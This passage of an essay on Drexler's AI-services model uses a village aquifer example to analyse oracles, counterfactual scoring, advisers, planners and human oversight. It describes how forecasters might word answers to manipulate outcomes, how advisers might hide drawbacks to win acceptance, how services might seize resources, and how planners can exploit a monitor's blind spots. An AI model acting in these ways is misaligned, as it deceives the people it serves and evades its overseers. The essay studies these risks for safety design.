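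The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. But such an order applies to one model at a time, and the same model might be running translators and hospital schedules as well as pumps. A local water authority with twelve meters and the right to set quotas would be better placed to protect the village, because its powers would match the extent of the aquifer. An oversight service could read the meters and warn the authority when the total passed 100 units. However, someone would have to set up a similar authority for each kind of joint harm, and would first have to know that the harm was possible.

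## Does a component that models the whole become a dangerous agent?

A service that warns the water authority when pumping passes 100 units only has to read twelve meters and add up the readings. The protective services that Wei Dai thought a pool would need have a much harder task, because they would have to predict what new technologies will do to a society, compare plans, and perhaps decide which other services to call on. A system that did all this well would have much of what makes a unified agent dangerous. Developers who tried to close the whole-system consequence gap this way might therefore build the kind of agent that Drexler hoped to do without.

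### Ngo's dilemma

Richard Ngo raises a similar worry in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. There may be no level of power in between that is both safe and competitive.

His doubts about combining services come from tasks that don't divide neatly. While writing the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the post. He doesn't object to modules as such, but he expects developers who insist on specifying, or even understanding, each module's role to lose to developers who let training determine the division of labour. And if nobody knows what each module is for, calling it a service means little,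 since we could equally call each lobe of a brain a service.

Ngo then considers the coordinating service, which combines the other components. It would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. Its training would probably have to run over arbitrarily long periods for it to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it acquired a goal of its own during training, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal.

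Rohin Shah replied that a service can have broad understanding, as translation shows. He agreed that a coordinating service with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said people could still monitor which services it called on and limit the information each one received. He also thought the coordinator could itself be made up of bounded services. Ngo had expected this answer, and said the disagreement would then be about how well such a coordinator competes. He added that a system able to carry out any task may have to operate over arbitrarily long periods, but that this too probably depends on how far tasks can be divided, which Shah agreed was the crux.

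Ngo also asked whether a service with a bounded objective would seize extra resources if it realised that it could. Shah said it would, but he hoped there would be no way to seize a lot of resources and put them to good use within the time allowed. The service would still be willing to seize resources, so this protection depends on the time limit being short. A coordinator with thirty years to finish its task would have plenty of time to seize resources and use them.

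A system can predict the distant future as part of a short task. For example, a forecaster may predict the water table thirty years from now and finish in a minute. It gains from long-range scheming only if distant results count towards its reward.

A coordinator could work the same way. Suppose it allocates water to all twelve farms for a year at a time, each unit of water yields one unit of harvest, and nothing after the year's end counts. It will allocate the full 120 units. If the water authority charges it 1.1 units of harvest for every unit drawn beyond the refill, it will stop at 100. The coordinator still optimizes only for this year, but somebody had to look much further ahead to set the charge. MONA, the training method that replaces later rewards with an overseer's approval, relies on a similar arrangement. Shah's answer therefore looks workable for an aquifer, but it is much less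 clear who could set the right yearly charges for a coordinator that runs a large company.

### The parts of an agent

Drexler sees no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, so he treats the unified agent as a possible departure from developing services. He says that people need to better understand what makes AI risky if they are to avoid that departure. Without a sharp boundary, it may be more useful to ask which parts an agent needs and how many of them a given component has.

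Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who acknowledge Drexler as a major inspiration, suggest that an agent has four components: goals, an understanding of its situation, the capacity to plan, and the capacity to act. Someone making tea wants a cup, knows where the kettle is, decides to go downstairs, and has hands. A person has all four, but often gets one or more of them from somebody else. A coach can suggest plans, but the client has to describe the situation first. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals.

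A consequence forecaster fully has only one of the four, an understanding of the situation. But turning it into a planner takes very little work. A short program could generate 1,000 irrigation plans, run the forecaster on each, and keep the plan with the largest predicted harvest.

| System | Goals | Understanding of the situation | Planning | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence forecaster | None beyond answering | Yes | No | Only through its answers |
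| Forecaster with the planning program | Supplied by the user | Yes | Yes | Only through its answers |
| The same, connected to the pumps | Supplied by the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes an agent, although it uses the same forecaster as the first row. If the user's goal is open-ended, such as the largest possible harvest forever, the result is close to Drexler's unified agent. A good model of the whole system would probably take more work to build than any other part of such an agent, so once someone has built one for safety, adding the other parts would take little work.

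Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think planning can in principle be free of ulterior motives, just as people can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to rob it. But they also say developers may struggle to create strong general-purpose planning without accidentally introducing some goal-directedness. A forecaster that only answers questions seems less exposed to this problem than a planner, but its developers' scoring method can still give it an incentive to influence the world.

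### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast can affect the event it describes. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this performativity and counts it among the fundamental problems with AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle asked to give the answer most likely to come true may word its answer in a way that makes it come true. But people want a forecast of danger to prove false because they acted on it.

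Rewarding accuracy is a bad idea in that case. Suppose the village wells have a 90 per cent chance of running dry if the farms carry on pumping, and a 5 per cent chance if they cut back. The farmers will cut back only if the forecast is above 60 per cent. If the forecaster answers 90 per cent, the farmers act and the wells probably survive, but its expected Brier score is 0.77 (lower is better). If it answers 60 per cent, the farmers carry on, and its expected score is 0.18. No other answer scores better, so training on published forecasts would push the forecaster towards the highest figure that the farmers would ignore, even if it had no wish to harm the village.

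Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way round the problem, the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the developers shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then do people read its answer. Occasionally, at random, they hide the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

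where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. Only the hidden cases count, and in those the answer can't influence anybody. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. In the village it would answer 90 per cent, and in most cases the farmers would read this and cut back.

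The design should work even for an oracle that would manipulate people into releasing it, because the oracle has already received its zero reward by the time anyone reads the answer. But the automatic scoring system must be safe from manipulation.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 with its forecast hidden made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero when forecasts were hidden but stayed well above zero when they were published. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best by answering 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would be accurate, but publishing it would raise the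 company's profit by three quarters.

A counterfactual oracle has drawbacks of its own. If the developers hide one answer in a hundred, the farms miss one warning in a hundred. The questions must be precise enough to score automatically, and a thirty-year forecast can't be scored until thirty years have passed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the system's planning model. No real warning is lost, but the planning model must then correctly predict what would happen without the warning.

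A pool with several forecasters has a further problem, because one forecaster's answer can depend on what another will say. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has disappeared. The first oracle's prediction could take this into account and describe a world in which people heard the second oracle's warning. In the valley, it might answer 5 per cent because the second oracle would warn the farmers. The same problem could easily arise among competing forecasting services, each with its own customers.

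Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is also vulnerable to joint effects. It makes the oracle choose from a list of answers too short to let it manipulate anyone. Suppose developers are confident that 5 bits, a choice among 32 answers, are harmless, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. If they can't check the first half before running the second oracle, the two halves might combine into a dangerous answer even if each is safe on its own.

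The pool could also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the risk to the wells if the farms draw 120 units and the risk if they draw 96. This helps a lot, because the farmers' choice between the plans doesn't change what each plan would do. But only the plan they choose produces an outcome to score. Suppose the smaller draw leaves a 10 per cent chance of dry wells and the larger one makes dry wells certain. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.09 if the farmers cut back. A false forecast that the wells will certainly run dry under both plans may persuade them to keep drawing 120 units, and it would then score a perfect 0. People could prevent this by sometimes picking a plan at random, but they would then sometimes have to carry out the plan that empties the aquifer.

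### Advice that has to win acceptance

Giving advice brings a forecaster closer to planning, because it has to choose what to recommend. An example shows what changes when developers optimise advice for its results if accepted, as Drexler suggests. Suppose an adviser can recommend a shared quota or a better pump timer, and that rejected advice is worth nothing:

| | Shared quota | Pump timer |
|---|---|---|
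| Value if the farmer follows it | 10 | 7 |
| Chance that the farmer accepts | 50% | 90% |
| Expected result of giving the advice | 5 | 6.3 |
| Expected result given acceptance | 10 | 7 |

An adviser optimised for results in the world recommends the timer, which may be sensible because half the farmers would refuse the quota. But the same objective rewards the adviser for making farmers say yes. If hiding the quota's drawbacks raised acceptance from 50 to 95 per cent, the quota's expected result would rise from 5 to 9.5, and the adviser would recommend it and hide the drawbacks. An adviser optimised for the results its advice would have if accepted recommends the quota without needing to hide anything, because the quota's value under that objective is 10 whatever the acceptance rate.

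Drexler argues that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is. This is correct for one farmer who either follows the advice or doesn't. It can fail if developers train the adviser on records of only the farmers who accepted. Suppose the quota is worth 16 to half the farmers and 4 to the rest, an average of 10. An adviser that learned to manipulate the second group into refusing, through how it worded the advice, would raise the average among those who accept to 16. Developers can avoid this by estimating the value for all the farmers, including those who refused, but that again requires a forecast.

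Even then, farmers who pick an adviser by how agreeable its suggestions sound will mostly buy from the maker of the timer. Developers can remove acceptance from the training objective, but buyers' choices can still favor advisers whose suggestions get accepted. Drexler would prefer advisers to offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, leaving out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Such an adviser doesn't need a single measure of what is good for the farmer, so it has less reason to push one choice.

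### Searching for a plan that passes

The problems so far have come from the forecaster, but even an honest forecaster can fail when a planner searches for plans the forecaster will approve.

Suppose the forecaster catches 99 per cent of harmful plans, and a planner submits 1,000 of them. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

On average, ten plans get through, and 69 submissions are enough to make it more likely than not that at least one will. This can happen without the planner intending any harm. Twelve farmers who keep adjusting a rejected plan until it passes are doing the same search by hand.

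How the planner chooses among the plans that pass also matters. Suppose it generates 100,000 plans, 1,000 of which are harmful, and the forecaster passes all the harmless plans and ten of the harmful ones. If the planner picks a passing plan at random, the chance of a harmful one is about one in 10,000, which might be tolerable. But harmful plans may offer larger harvests because they take too much water, in which case a planner that picks the largest harvest will very likely pick one of the ten. The same forecaster can therefore be good enough for a planner that takes the first acceptable plan but useless for one that searches hard for the best.

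In practice, the forecaster's errors would probably cluster. If its model treats two connected aquifers as separate, it may pass every plan that drains one through the other. Clustering makes a bad plan less likely to pass by chance when a planner submits a few varied plans, but a planner that finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly. Training a planner on the forecaster's scores would make this worse, because training is a long search for whatever scores well.

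### Does it matter who carries out the plan?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks this sort of search is dangerous in itself. In a September 2021 discussion with him, Ngo suggested that an AI system might understand the world much better than people do while being much less of an agent, and might write down plans for people to examine instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked what would make this safe. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, he said, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence directly to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email.

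He has tried to explain this by asking people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine that makes paperclips. It has no mind and emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine's outputs will reflect that. The machine, like the planning program that picks the largest harvest, has no will, so the example directly challenges Drexler's argument that a system without a will lacks the dangerous properties of an agent.

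*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reports a conversation in which a speaker called John makes the same diagnosis. He thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search itself, and that people mistakenly locate it in the AI system that decides and acts. If so, an oracle that only outputs plans that would work would also have the problem. A related discussion includes an example in which a system advises somebody who is playing chess against a grandmaster. The system tells the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that the player knows about his affair, and tries to lose gracefully. The system never acted, and an innocent player could have asked the question without knowing why it worked.

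Ngo then proposed a planner that only considers hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system was possible and might be noticeably less dangerous, though training might not produce it. But he argued that if somebody gave it the real world as its hypothetical situation, it would become the dangerous planner without any internal change. Ngo also asked whether training could make a system spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines would still be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators.

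Yudkowsky was talking about extremely powerful plans. He believes that whoever first builds very advanced AI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His stand-in example is nanomachines that melt the world's graphics processors. He was less worried about weaker work, and thought an AI system might prove theorems far beyond human ability without becoming an agent. He also didn't rule out a system that designed nanomachines without understanding people, though he didn't expect one.

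A quota for twelve farms is a very weak plan by this standard, because a person can find it by division and check it by multiplication. Yudkowsky's argument applies more strongly as plans become harder to find and check, and those are also the cases in which a model of the whole would be most useful to a pool.

This concern applies less to a forecaster that only assesses plans people have already written, since it doesn't search through possible actions. But it is easy to move from assessing plans to searching for them. Yudkowsky told Ngo that thinking up experiments already involves planning, because a scientist has to search for a set-up whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues intend Scientist AI to suggest experiments, and suggesting even a harmless one means recommending an action.

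### Will people keep making the decisions?

Even if a forecaster starts out separate from the planner and the pumps, its owner may later connect them. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that AI tools, which only inform or advise, come under pressure to become agents, because an agent gets more done than a tool that has to wait for a person at every step. He also thinks agents will be better at the intellectual work itself, because they can choose which data to gather and which calculation to try next.

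Ngo gives a similar account of a company in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system suggests or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. The separate services then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

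Drexler accepts part of the argument about speed. Fast reactions are an advantage in missile defence, vehicle control and high-frequency trading, so people will hand over such decisions to AI systems. He thinks strategy is different because its quality matters more than its speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can quickly pick one. People can also approve a fast response in advance. For example, American planners developed nuclear strategy over decades, yet it allows for a very fast counterstrike. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority because the gains from giving it up shrink as the risks grow.

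This seems right for the aquifer. The water authority sets quotas once a year and loses nothing by taking a week to decide them. The power line that fails when all the pumps start at four in the morning needs a faster response, but the authority can approve in advance a rule that staggers the pumps.

Ngo and Shah disagreed about how much control a person in this position has. Shah compared it to using Google Maps, where he follows nearly every instruction but checks that the route doesn't take him down a closed road. Ngo thought this amounted to the AI system acting freely while a person stood ready to stop it. In his view, the system would be like today's chief executives and the people like boards of directors. Shah replied that people have considerable control over chief executives, at least compared with a superintelligence that pursues a long-term goal.

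The options on Drexler's list also depend on how they were selected. If a planner searches 100,000 plans and shows the authority the three with the largest harvests, all three may come from the ten harmful plans that the forecaster missed. Any plan the official chooses will then drain the aquifer. Human choice protects the village only if the official can recognise the fault, or if the plans were selected on more than the size of the harvest.

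In his discussion of design services, Drexler acknowledges that an AI system for engineering design fits the usual description of a dangerous agent, because it models the world, makes plans and talks to people. He answers that no component has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world, and that the usual pressure for efficiency discourages off-task activity.

That is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals. But a design service that simulates and scores many candidates is searching for designs that a forecaster rates highly, and that search can exploit the forecaster's errors. Engineers can build and test a pump, and if the design is bad they lose a pump, but nobody can build a second valley to test a water plan. An approval model would only add another filter whose errors a planner could exploit. Monitoring products in use works for slow harms, but Drexler himself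 says that systems that give people what they think they want can still cause enormous problems.

### The separations that would have to hold

Modelling the whole system does not by itself turn a component into an agent. A forecaster can know a great deal about the system and still only answer questions. Whether it continues to do only that depends mainly on what people connect it to.

The component's reward must not depend on the effects of its answers. Hidden test cases achieve this for questions that a machine can mark in a reasonable time. For the rest, developers have to train it on shorter questions and hope that honest answering carries over. If the component also advises farmers, neither its training nor its sales should reward it for getting them to accept the advice. This second condition is harder to meet, because a private company that ignores what its customers like will probably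 lose them. A public water authority could pay for the advice instead.

The planner should have only limited access to the forecaster. The authority could cap the number of plans that each service may submit, keep the scores out of the planner's training, and send the final choice to a second forecaster that the planner has never used. If the second forecaster also missed 1 per cent of harmful plans, independently of the first, only 1 per cent of the harmful plans selected in the first search would pass. A second forecaster built on the same foundation model as the first would catch fewer.

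A coordinating service needs to be judged on results over a short period, with charges for long-term effects set from outside. The power to act should also stay outside the service. A fixed rule that can only block plans gives the forecaster some influence over the valley, but much less than it would have if it could choose plans and carry them out.

All these precautions make the system slower or less useful to somebody, and the forecaster can't enforce any of them. The forecaster also becomes more tempting to misuse as it improves. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes access to an oracle as a potentially powerful resource, and notes that advice meant for a defender may also enable sabotage. If the authority can use the forecaster to learn which combinations of pumps would drain the aquifer, a water company could use it to learn how much it can take before anyone notices.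 The authority would therefore have to control who may ask questions. It would also have to inspect what customers have connected to the answers, because a farmer who is tired of approving irrigation plans could link the forecaster to the pumps in an afternoon.
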